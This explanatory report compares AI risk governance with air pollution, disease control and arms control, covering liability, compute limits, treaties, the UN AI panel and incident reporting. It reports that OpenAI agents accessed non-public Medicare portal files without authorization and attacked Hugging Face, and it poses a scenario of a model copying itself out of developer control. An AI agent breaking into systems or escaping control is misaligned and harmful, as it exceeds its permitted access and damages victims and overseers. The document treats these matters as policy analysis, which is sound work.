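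Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the threshold for catastrophe is known, the threat of crossing it enforces the agreement. But he told Climate Central that uncertainty about the real climate threshold can never fall low enough for this to work. An uncertain threshold is still better than none, because people contribute even less when they face only gradual damage, according to experiments reviewed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

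Dahlgren observes in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that people discussing AI also speak of a point of no return. Nobody can say which system would pass it, but governments could instead agree on a red line, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves. Every developer would then know what to do, unlike the students in the uncertain groups. But a developer that went just over the line would probably suffer no disaster, so governments would have to impose the penalty themselves.

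### Where AI fits the pattern

The table answers the six questions from the previous section for the three environmental problems and for an accident or misuse involving frontier AI.

| | Smoke and sulphur | Ozone layer | Carbon dioxide | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who causes and who bears the harm** | Homes, vehicles and industry; mostly people nearby | Makers and users of a few chemicals; everyone | Nearly everyone; everyone, the poor most | A few developers, or criminals using their systems; mostly outsiders |
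| **Cost of restraint against rivals** | Modest | Small once substitutes existed | High for heavy industry | Possibly customers and a technical lead |
| **Whether outsiders can measure compliance** | Yes, in chimneys and streets | Yes, in the atmosphere | Yes, from fuel use | Computing power, in part; risk, poorly |
| **Substitute** | Cleaner fuels and filters | Other chemicals | Increasingly, for electricity and cars | Weaker or narrower systems, for some tasks |
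| **Failures needed for disaster** | Very many | Many | Very many | Possibly one |
| **Whether damage can be undone** | Air clears within days, though illness remains | Over decades | Over centuries or longer | Not once copies of a dangerous model have spread |

AI risk is like air pollution in that producers pass the harm on to others. In one respect AI looks easier to control than smoke, because there are few frontier developers, as there were few makers of CFCs. The comparison fits poorly on measurement, substitutes and the number of failures, and these differences weaken the proposals borrowed from environmental policy.

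### Charging developers for the risk

The simplest proposal is to make developers pay for the damage they do. Grey and Segerie argue that the threat of rejection by regulators, enormous lawsuits and a lost reputation keeps drug companies from competing by cutting corners on safety, although they too are in a hurry to reach the market. AI companies face little of this, and their customers find it hard to judge how safe a system is.

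Liability works when the company can afford the damages. Suppose a developer runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so society gains from a precaution that removes the risk for $500 million a year. But a company worth $200 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $200 million a year and it will not buy the precaution. Liability becomes weaker as the possible disaster gets worse, and after a disaster that killed everyone there would be no court to award damages. It works much better for harms the size of the Hugging Face attack.

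A tax on risk avoids this problem because the developer pays before anything goes wrong. The government would charge $1 billion a year until the developer removed the risk. But to set that charge, somebody has to know that the chance is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The EPA could count tons of sulphur, but methods for evaluating AI are "underdeveloped", according to a UN report quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. Drug regulators can use clinical trials to learn roughly how dangerous a product is, and AI regulators have nothing as good.

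A government could instead tax something it can count, such as chips, an option Jones considers. This is like taxing coal rather than sulphur. A power station can reduce its sulphur tax by installing a filter, but it pays the same coal tax with or without one. A chip tax could slow all developers down and raise money for safety research, but it would give no developer a reason to be more careful than its competitors.

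### Limiting computing power

Tradable permits for computing power have the same weakness, and they also let one developer concentrate that power in a single model. Suppose a government set a ceiling of 100 units and gave ten developers 10 units each. If they could trade, one rich developer might buy the other 90 and train one model on all 100. That model may be far more dangerous than ten trained on 10 units each, whereas it makes little difference which chimney a ton of sulphur comes from, because the total matters most. A limit on the computing power used to train any one model would deal with this danger better than a market would. The limit would have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing.

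Computing power is at least concentrated enough to regulate. The United States hosts 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known clusters of AI chips, and China hosts 15%, according to The Indian Express, so two governments could limit most of it. But the Montreal Protocol on ozone worked because countries outside it lost access to a large market in CFCs, and the same concentration of computing power would make a similar trade penalty hard to use against either country. If most countries agreed on AI limits and the United States stayed out, a ban on trade in chips would cut the members off from the leading chip designers and harm the United States much less.

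### Requiring safety technology

Governments could also require specific safety measures, as they required catalytic converters. Inspectors would then only have to check that the measures are in place, without having to quantify risk. This works for security against theft, for example, where good practice is well known.

It is less clear that regulators could require anything that would protect against loss of control. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues wrote in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024) that no technique could reliably make an AI system follow human values. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more optimistic. Dahlgren quotes him as saying that about 40 known measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of the danger. If he is right, the main task is to make companies use existing measures, as it was with smoke.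 But even he claims only that these measures would reduce the danger, and a large reduction may not be enough when a single failure could cause a disaster.

Another approach, taken from the American car rules, is to set a deadline for a standard that no company can yet meet, and let companies work out how to meet it. Carmakers could keep selling older designs while they tried. An AI developer could also keep selling its existing models, but customers who want the next model's abilities have no safer product to buy instead, so pressure to relax the deadline would be strong.

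### A framework convention

Cass-Beggs and colleagues, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, propose a treaty in two stages. States would first sign a framework convention that sets out shared aims, such as spreading AI's benefits and reducing its global risks. Detailed protocols would follow, beginning with one on public safety. They cite the climate convention as one example, and the 1979 air pollution convention took the same form.

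The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. Those with negligible risk would need no international rules. Developers of systems with manageable risk would need a licence that met common standards, including protection against theft of the model. Systems with a higher but tolerable risk could exist only in a joint international laboratory, where no company or country would be racing another. Nobody could build a system with unacceptable risk until adequate safety methods existed.

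Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest looking at other industries to decide how much risk is acceptable. Nuclear plants, for example, usually have to keep the chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. That limit is less strict than it sounds. If ten AI developers each ran that risk for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1%, and an AI disaster might be global, while a damaged reactor core is a local emergency. The tiers also work only if someone can tell which tier a system belongs in before it is built.

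Framework conventions on the environment have had mixed results. The ozone convention of 1985 led to binding limits within two years, the air pollution convention took six, and the climate convention has still not stopped emissions from rising. Costs, substitutes and penalties seem to have mattered more than the form of the treaty. A framework might still save time, because governments could negotiate the easier protocols while they argued about the others. The proposal also allows a core group to begin the safety protocol, although the protocol would eventually have to cover every country.

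### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as independent experts, first met in March 2026. People often compare it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, which makes the text cautious but hard for them to disown later. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that such bodies need both scientific credibility and political acceptance, and lose their authority if they neglect either.

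The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, shortly before the UN's dialogue in Geneva. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights, and its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing abilities. The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. The next report is due in time for a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, and the panel plans short briefs on fast-moving issues.

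A yearly reporting cycle is much shorter than the IPCC's, which takes five to seven years, but AI also changes faster than the climate. The panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold between yearly reports.

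The panel also depends on the companies it studies. Climate scientists have measured carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian mountain since 1958 without needing any oil company's cooperation, whereas many of the tools for judging AI safety rely on the limited test data that developers choose to disclose. The monitoring network of 1979, which showed each government how much harm its neighbours were doing to it, may therefore be a better model than the IPCC. An AI equivalent would collect incidents and test results from each developer, but the panel lacks the access to do this. Even then, better science would not remove the incentive to free ride. Emissions have kept rising even though the IPCC has made the causes of climate change very hard to dispute.

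### Starting at home

Many countries could act without waiting for a treaty. Safety rules for aviation and food, like the nuclear rules mentioned earlier, began locally or nationally and spread from there. Blomquist and colleagues think that starting this way with AI would let governments use regulators they already have. It would also keep responsibility clear, because nobody could avoid acting by calling the problem everyone's responsibility.

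Clean air supports this argument up to a point, because local rules benefited the people who adopted them. Since 2019, London has charged the owners of older, dirtier vehicles to drive in its Ultra Low Emission Zone. WAM's *Dirty air kills eight million deaths worldwide in 2023, costs $8.1 trillion* (2026) cites an Imperial College London study that found this and other measures have cut deaths linked to toxic air in the city by around 40%. A mayor can defend such a charge to voters because they breathe the city's air.

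A country gains from cutting a harm only to the extent that the harm falls on its own people. A government can sometimes protect them by moving the harm elsewhere, as Britain did with its tall chimneys. With AI, a government could have its developers share new cyber defences with domestic banks and hospitals first, leaving foreign ones unprepared for the same attacks. Its voters would be safer, but the total danger might be no smaller.

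National rules also have the most effect in the countries where AI developers are based. The United States could make much of the world safer by regulating its own companies, and if Jones's estimates are roughly right, protecting American lives would alone justify a large effort. Most other countries can regulate how people use AI but not how companies build it. Many also lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*.

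Countries with large markets could also refuse AI systems that had not passed certain tests, and a developer might then find it simplest to test every system it sells. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that a new technical standard to stop oil tankers from polluting the sea spread through the world's fleet partly because coastal states could turn non-complying ships away from their ports. Market restrictions would not cover systems that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was using its models when they attacked Hugging Face, or open-weight models that anyone can download.

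The timing may also differ. Parliament acted four years after the London smog, and councils then spent decades extending the smoke bans, while the damage continued at a rate the country could survive. Starting with national rules suits AI if small failures come before a large one. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that they will, and a good reason for national governments to begin by requiring developers to report such incidents.

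## Disease control: finding and containing a threat before it spreads

Since the 1890s, governments have promised to warn one another of outbreaks, because a country that hears of an epidemic early can often stop it cheaply. AI mostly lacks a reporting duty of this kind. Smoke and carbon dioxide do damage gradually, but an infection can spread from one person to millions within months, so disease control depends on speed as well as on every country taking part.

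### The parts of the response

*Surveillance* means watching for disease all the time. Doctors report certain diagnoses, laboratories test samples, and many cities check their sewage for viruses. *Notification* means passing the news from a clinic to the national government and from there to other countries. Officials then isolate people who are ill and *quarantine* those who may have caught the disease but show no signs of it yet. *Vaccination* makes people immune before they are exposed to the disease. Nobody has a vaccine against a virus that has only just appeared, so at first officials must rely on the other measures.

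Laboratories that study dangerous microbes could start an outbreak, so laboratories work at one of four *biosafety levels*. At level 1, researchers handle harmless microbes on an open bench. At level 3, for germs that can kill people who breathe them in, such as the bacteria that cause tuberculosis, the ventilation draws air inwards so that none leaks out. At level 4, which is used for Ebola, researchers usually wear sealed suits with their own air supply. The last person to die of smallpox was a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. She fell ill in 1978, the year after the disease stopped spreading in nature.

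### How many people have to be immune

The *basic reproduction number*, R₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Suppose a fraction p of the population is immune and people mix at random. Then a fraction p of the contacts that would have passed on the disease no longer do so, and each case leads to R₀(1 − p) new ones. The outbreak shrinks if that number is below 1:

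R₀(1 − p) < 1, which means that p > 1 − 1/R₀

With an R₀ of 5, the threshold for herd immunity is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. If only 70% of people are immune, each case leads to 1.5 more, so 100 cases become 150 and then 225. If 90% are immune, each case leads to half a case, so 100 become 50 and then 25, and the outbreak ends after about 200 cases in all. For measles, whose R₀ is usually estimated at 12 to 18, the threshold is 92% to 94%. When a vaccine sometimes fails, the share of people vaccinated has to be higher than the threshold. If a vaccine protects nine out of ten people who receive it, health workers have to vaccinate 89% of the population to make 80% immune.

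When immunity is above the threshold, even people who cannot have the vaccine are fairly safe. This *herd immunity* is a public good from which nobody can be excluded, and that encourages free riding. A parent who worries about side effects gains little by vaccinating a child when nearly everyone else is immune. The national average can also be misleading, because if 90% of a country is immune but everybody in one town has refused the vaccine, each early case in that town still leads to five more.

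Most attacks that use AI would not spare the unprotected in this way, because an attacker chooses targets, while a virus reaches people by chance. If 80% of hospitals have repaired a flaw in their software, a criminal can look for the other 20%, and those hospitals are no safer than before. The formula does fit programs that copy themselves between machines, but the threshold for these may be extremely high. If one infected computer could infect 1,000 others, 99.9% of computers would need the repair.

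### Smallpox and polio

In 1959 the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox, but it had little money for the work until 1967. Smallpox still infected 10 to 15 million people in more than 30 countries that year. The campaign first tried to vaccinate at least 80% of the population. Its teams then found that they could often stop the disease with fewer vaccinations if they searched for every case, isolated the patient and vaccinated everyone nearby. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the world free of the disease in May 1980.

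The campaign to eradicate smallpox cost about $300 million, with two-thirds paid by countries that had the disease, and it has saved more than $1 billion a year since. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine and the United States gave money and staff, although they were Cold War enemies. Neither country gained an advantage over the other from the survival of smallpox.

Smallpox was unusually easy to find because nearly everyone who caught it developed an obvious rash, and it did not live in animals. One vaccination protected a person for years, and the freeze-dried vaccine survived hot weather. Teams could therefore reach the last places where the virus was still spreading, even in regions at war.

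Polio has been much harder to eradicate than smallpox. In 1988, when polio was causing about 350,000 cases a year, governments launched a campaign that they hoped would end it by 2000. Cases have fallen by more than 99%, but the wild virus has survived in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Those two countries and Malawi recorded six cases in 2021, and in 2024 Afghanistan and Pakistan recorded 99. The campaign has cost about $20 billion, far more than the one against smallpox even after allowing for inflation.

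Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread far before anybody notices. Children need several doses, and the weakened virus in the oral vaccine occasionally regains its strength and spreads where too few people are immune. Distrust has made polio even harder to control. In 2011 the CIA used a fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan to look for Osama bin Laden. Militant leaders then banned polio vaccination in areas they controlled, and gunmen have killed many vaccinators. International inspectors of AI companies would also be suspected of spying, perhaps with more reason, because the companies' files are worth stealing.

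### The duty to warn other countries

The *International Health Regulations* are the main rules on reporting outbreaks, and they bind 196 countries. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after China was late to report SARS, a new lung disease. SARS had appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to WHO until February 2003. The disease went on to kill nearly 800 people in several countries. China had not broken the old regulations, which required reports only of cholera, plague and yellow fever.

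The new regulations rely mainly on four questions instead of a list of diseases. A country must be able to assess an urgent event within 48 hours of hearing about it. Officials ask whether the event seriously affects public health, is unusual or unexpected, could well spread abroad, and is likely to lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If any two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Countries must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and polio.

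WHO can act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them, which makes an outbreak harder to hide. After consulting a committee of experts, its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" and recommend what countries should do. But the recommendations are not binding, and a government that breaks the International Health Regulations faces no penalty.

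COVID-19 showed the limits of this system. On 31 December 2019 health officials in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases. WHO learned of it from that public announcement, asked China for details the next day and received a reply on 3 January. On 20 January China confirmed that people were infecting one another. WHO's committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January, when WHO knew of 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

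An independent panel that reviewed these events for WHO's members in 2021 concluded that WHO could have made the declaration by 22 January. It also called February 2020 a "lost month" because most governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. An earlier declaration would have gained about a week, but a faster response by governments would have gained several.

Countries that report outbreaks promptly may suffer for it, which gives other governments a reason to wait. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly reported a new Covid-19 variant, Omicron, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa.

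Governments amended the regulations in 2024, adding a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", but no penalties. The changes took effect in September 2025. The United States, one of the countries best able to detect a new disease, rejected the amendments and in January 2026 left WHO, the organisation that receives the warnings.

The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's members vote, also adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains that countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous microbe would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return companies would share the vaccines, tests and drugs they made using that information. Participating companies would aim to give WHO access to 20% of what they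 produced in a pandemic.

Talks in July 2026 ended without a consensus. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic data. That would make it hard to establish who owed anything in return. When negotiators met again in September, they were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), from the advocacy group Third World Network. After another round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new goal. The agreement was therefore still not open for signature in December 2026, seven years after the outbreak in Wuhan.

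### Safety levels for AI

The AI industry's most visible borrowing from disease control is a set of names. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that defined "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories. Level 2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and for these the policy called for better protection against theft and stronger barriers to misuse. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own thresholds under other names.

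Biologists assign a microbe's level based on what they already know about it, such as how it spreads and how often it kills, but a developer has to assign a level to a model that did not exist a few months earlier. In May 2025 Anthropic applied level 3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out, from its tests, that the model needed it. This was cautious, but biologists seldom have to classify a microbe on that basis.

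Another difference is that public authorities set the rules for laboratories in many countries, while an AI developer can rewrite its own policy. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. AI companies also make money by letting as many people as possible use their models, while laboratories want to keep their microbes inside. The levels still help a company decide in advance which precautions should go with which abilities, but they provide much weaker assurance than the laboratory comparison suggests.

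### Two incidents and the 24-hour rule

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how far the reporting of AI incidents falls short of the standard that governments have set for disease. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The table's dates for the Australian case come from documents presented to the country's parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The dates for the second incident, an attack on Hugging Face, come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

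| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident** | 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States) | 11 to 13 July |
| **OpenAI learned of its agents' part** | By 12 August | 20 July |
| **The victim found out** | 11 September, from an email OpenAI had sent on 10 September | By 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack |

The health regulations bind governments, not companies. If OpenAI had been under the same deadlines, it would have had 48 hours to assess the Medicare incident and another 24 to give notice. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so the company would have had to tell Australia by 15 August, 26 days before it did.

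Even perfect compliance with such a rule would have removed less than half of the delay. The email went out 83 days after the incident, and OpenAI did not know about the incident for up to 54 of those days. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company found out only because it was reviewing its agents' past behaviour after the Hugging Face attack. The Australian government's own systems had not detected the incident either. Surveillance also failed in the Hugging Face attack, where the victim raised the alarm and OpenAI took four more days to work out that its agents were probably responsible.

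Australia was slow to notice the warning. OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for tips from the public, which is checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Officials opened the email after about 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. To avoid such delays, the health regulations require every country to have a contact point that WHO can reach at any hour. Governments could do the same for AI immediately and at very little cost.

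OpenAI has accepted much of the blame. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged it should have done more to notify the government promptly.

Some deadlines for reporting AI incidents already exist. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and New York's 72-hour limit applies from January 2027. A European code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's law mainly covers events that involve death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, so it would probably not have required a report about Medicare.

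On 10 November 2026, Australia's government announced a law that would require developers of frontier AI to report incidents "rapidly", allow independent tests of their models and answer to a new regulator. According to a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government had not yet said which companies the law would cover, when it would begin or how large the penalties would be. A review of the Medicare incident recommended looking at ways to protect companies that report near misses.

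According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee went further by proposing clear deadlines. It also wanted to stop regulators from using a company's compulsory reports to penalise it, though they could still investigate independently. South Africa's experience with Omicron supports this protection. If a report leads straight to punishment, a developer has a reason not to look very hard at what its agents have been doing. But the protection should not cover a company that reports late, since that would remove the reason to hurry.

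### Why developers plan so little for failure

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what happens when prevention fails. Their policies explain how they will test a model and when they will hold it back, but contain much less about what developers, governments and the operators of power grids or data centres should do together in an emergency. In a crisis, these organisations would have to hold crucial conversations for the first time or act without knowing how the others were likely to react.

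Even very good prevention will sometimes fail. If safeguards work 99% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent dangerous situations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Mengesha still thinks prevention deserves most of the effort, but expects the next dollar or hour to do more good if spent preparing a response.

Mengesha uses the theory of public goods to explain why preparedness is neglected. Preparing for a disaster benefits everyone it would otherwise have hurt, but the burden falls on the developer that has to slow down, release its model to fewer people, or pay for staff and equipment it hopes never to use. Each developer therefore leaves the job to others.

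Diffuse benefits are only part of the explanation, because most of the benefits of prevention are diffuse too, and developers do spend money on that. Another of Mengesha's reasons better explains the difference. A detailed emergency plan reveals what a company would sacrifice and limits what its managers can do later, and companies prefer to stay vague with regulators and competitors. Prevention also has commercial value because customers like a model that reliably refuses to do harm, while few will choose a supplier for its emergency plan.

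Mengesha proposes a public register of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. Developers, cloud computing companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority running the register would compare the plans, look for gaps and hold exercises. A company might also have to deposit money that it would lose if it failed to act when its own stated conditions were met. One country could start the register alone or with a few partners, without waiting for a global treaty.

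In October 2019 an international index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, and both then had high death rates during the pandemic. Written plans are not enough, and Mengesha accepts that companies might file plans they have no ability or intention to carry out. The exercises and deposits are therefore the most valuable part of the proposal, and developers are likely to resist them most. Governments may also refuse to pay for a response to AI disasters until they have had one, just as the modern health regulations came after SARS.

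### What carries over to AI

The six questions used for air pollution also apply to disease. The table separates the two old diseases from a new one such as COVID-19, because officials knew much more about the old ones.

| | Smallpox and polio | A new pandemic disease | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who causes the harm, and who bears it** | People who infect others without meaning to; they and their neighbours suffer first | The same, then people everywhere | A few developers, or criminals using their systems; mostly outsiders |
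| **Cost of restraint against rivals** | Hardly any | Lost trade and travel | Possibly customers and a technical lead |
| **Whether outsiders can measure compliance** | Yes, from cases and sewage | Mostly, once a test exists | Computing power, in part; risk, poorly |
| **Substitute** | None needed, since nobody wants the disease | Remote work, for some people | Weaker or narrower systems, for some tasks |
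| **Failures needed for disaster** | One remaining source can restart the spread | Possibly one | Possibly one |
| **Whether damage can be undone** | Not deaths, but officials can stop an outbreak | Not deaths, but immunity builds up | Not once copies of a dangerous model have spread |

Early warning applies well to AI. If one developer finds that its agents break into other people's computers, its competitors can check their own agents for the same behaviour, and possible victims can improve their defences. OpenAI would probably not have found the Medicare incident without the alarm at Hugging Face. The weakest-link pattern also applies, though there are far fewer places to watch than with disease.

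A country with an outbreak suffers from it first, so it has its own reasons to fight it. By contrast, the agent that got into the Medicare portal did OpenAI no direct harm, and the company might have lost little if nobody had found out. Reporting by AI developers will therefore need more enforcement than reporting by countries, and even countries often report late.

Health officials also have *case definitions*, which state the symptoms and test results that make somebody a case of measles, for example, so that doctors in Peru and Norway count the same thing. AI has no agreed equivalent. If Australian officials had applied the four questions from the health regulations to the Medicare incident, they might have disagreed about whether to warn other countries. The incident was certainly unusual, but nobody was likely to restrict trade because of it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare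 web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor". Whether other countries had to fear similar break-ins was a matter of judgement, so one official might have counted two yeses and sent a warning while another counted one and sent nothing.

The lack of definitions also makes it hard to tell whether things are getting worse. The number of recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, according to the World Internet Conference, which used a database that the OECD compiles from news reports. A twentyfold rise in measles would mean an epidemic, but much of this rise may mean only that more people use AI and more journalists write about it. A short list of known dangers would be a poor solution because, as with SARS, the next incident may not be on it. A set of questions with worked examples, covering near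 misses as well as harm, would be more useful.

Copies are a more serious problem. After smallpox was eradicated, WHO persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over, and the only two official collections left are in the United States and Russia. Anyone who has downloaded an AI model can copy it in minutes or hours, and no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone. While a model stays on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off, so containment can work much as it does in a laboratory until the developer publishes the model's files or somebody steals them.

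A dangerous AI model may also be valuable, which is seldom true of a disease. It may be a company's best product and help thousands of scientists with their work, whereas nobody lost anything they wanted when smallpox disappeared. The nearest parallel in disease control is bird flu. Governments order farmers to kill whole flocks, and many governments pay for the healthy birds so that farmers will report the disease instead of hiding it. Paying an AI company to withdraw a model that earns billions of dollars would cost far more, and it would reward the company for building something dangerous.

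### How long containment could last

Even if every leading company kept its most dangerous models closed, others would eventually release open models with the same abilities. The gap between the best closed and open models gives a rough idea of how long that would take. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap at about a year in 2024. In 2025, using a different measure, it put the average gap at about three months. The Singapore group gave a range of 3 to 12 months in 2026.

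Suppose that on 1 January a closed model becomes able to find and exploit flaws in hospital software. If downloadable models lag three months behind, criminals could download one with that ability at the beginning of April. If the lag is a year, hospitals would have until the following January to repair their systems. In the Australian case, 83 days passed before the victim received a warning, and a similar delay here would use up nearly all of the three months.

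These figures are only a guide, because they come from general tests and the lag for a particular ability may be longer or shorter. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, so they may have more time than a comparison of release dates implies. The lag could grow if companies that publish open models withheld the most dangerous ones, either by choice or because governments required it.

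Delay helps only if people use the time to prepare. Quarantine slowed COVID-19 while companies developed vaccines. Britain approved the first fully tested one in December 2020, nearly 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. The G7 countries have since backed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If open models are only three months behind closed ones, the people who defend hospitals, banks and power grids will have to prepare about that quickly each time a closed model gains a dangerous new ability.

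## Peace between states: holding back when a rival might not

The United States and the Soviet Union could fight smallpox together because neither lost anything to the other by doing so. But a country that disarms while its enemy does not may lose the next war. AI creates a similar problem when a company or country fears that slowing down for safety will only let a rival overtake it. Governments have worked on the military version since 1945, with mixed results.

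### Is peace a public good?

Peace between two countries meets both tests for a public good. If India and Pakistan do not fight, one person's safety takes nothing from another's, and nobody can exclude the neighbours who would otherwise receive refugees or fallout. The 1999 volume edited by Kaul, Grunberg and Stern includes a chapter by Ruben Mendez called "Peace as a Global Public Good". It also has a chapter on preventing wars by David Hamburg and Jane Holl, who had helped lead the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict. The commission's research estimated that seven international interventions in the 1990s cost about $200 billion and that earlier action would have saved about $130 billion. Governments often wait anyway, because a country that pays for early mediation gets only a small part of the saving.

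Protection from attack is a separate good, and countries can exclude one another from it. NATO members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but Ukraine is not a member and had no such promise when Russia invaded in 2022. Finland and Sweden then joined after decades outside the alliance. They would have had little reason to join if NATO had protected them anyway. An alliance's protection is therefore closer to a club good than to a public good. Protecting one member can also leave less protection for others, because a brigade stationed in Norway cannot guard Turkey at the same time.

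Inside an alliance, however, the threat of retaliation protects every member at once. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser analysed how this affects spending in a 1966 paper, *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. A large, rich member values each extra unit of defence more than a small one does, so it keeps buying after the small member would have stopped. The small member then has more protection than it would have bought for itself, so it spends little. In 1964 the United States spent about 9% of its national income on defence and Luxembourg less than 2%. Portugal, one of NATO's poorest members, spent far more than its size would suggest, but it was fighting to keep its African colonies, and only Portugal benefited from that.

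Some parties also gain from war. An aggressor may win territory, and weapons manufacturers sell more. Norway, which was not a combatant, earned record sums from oil and gas in 2022 because the war in Ukraine drove up energy prices. Peace is still non-rival and non-excludable in these cases, but not everyone wants more of it. The same may be true of AI safety, since a government that expects to win an AI race may prefer the race to an agreement that stops it.

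### A fragile record

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, counted 61 armed conflicts in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. It counts a conflict when fighting that involves at least one government kills 25 or more people in a year. Most of the 2024 conflicts were civil wars rather than failures of peace between states. But Russia was at war with Ukraine, and in 2025 brief fighting broke out between India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, and Thailand and Cambodia. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that in November 2026 Taiwanese officials still expected a ceasefire in Ukraine to be a priority when the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met.

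The strongest powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War ended in 1953, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. It is hard to say how much credit treaties and institutions deserve for this. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1953, the world would still have had a 48% chance of getting through 73 years without one. The record is therefore consistent with either a safe system or a fairly dangerous one that has been lucky.

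There is some evidence that luck helped keep the peace. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) ask whether a military AI system would leave room for this kind of disobedience in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

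### Two games

People often describe the nuclear arms race and the AI race with one of two simple games. In each game, two parties, A and B, choose whether to hold back or press on. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A presses on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

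**Chicken**

| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A presses on** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever B does, A does better by pressing on: A gets 4 rather than 3 if B holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if B presses on. The same is true for B, so both press on and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back. The earlier example, in which ten countries each decline to pay for a public good, has the same structure.

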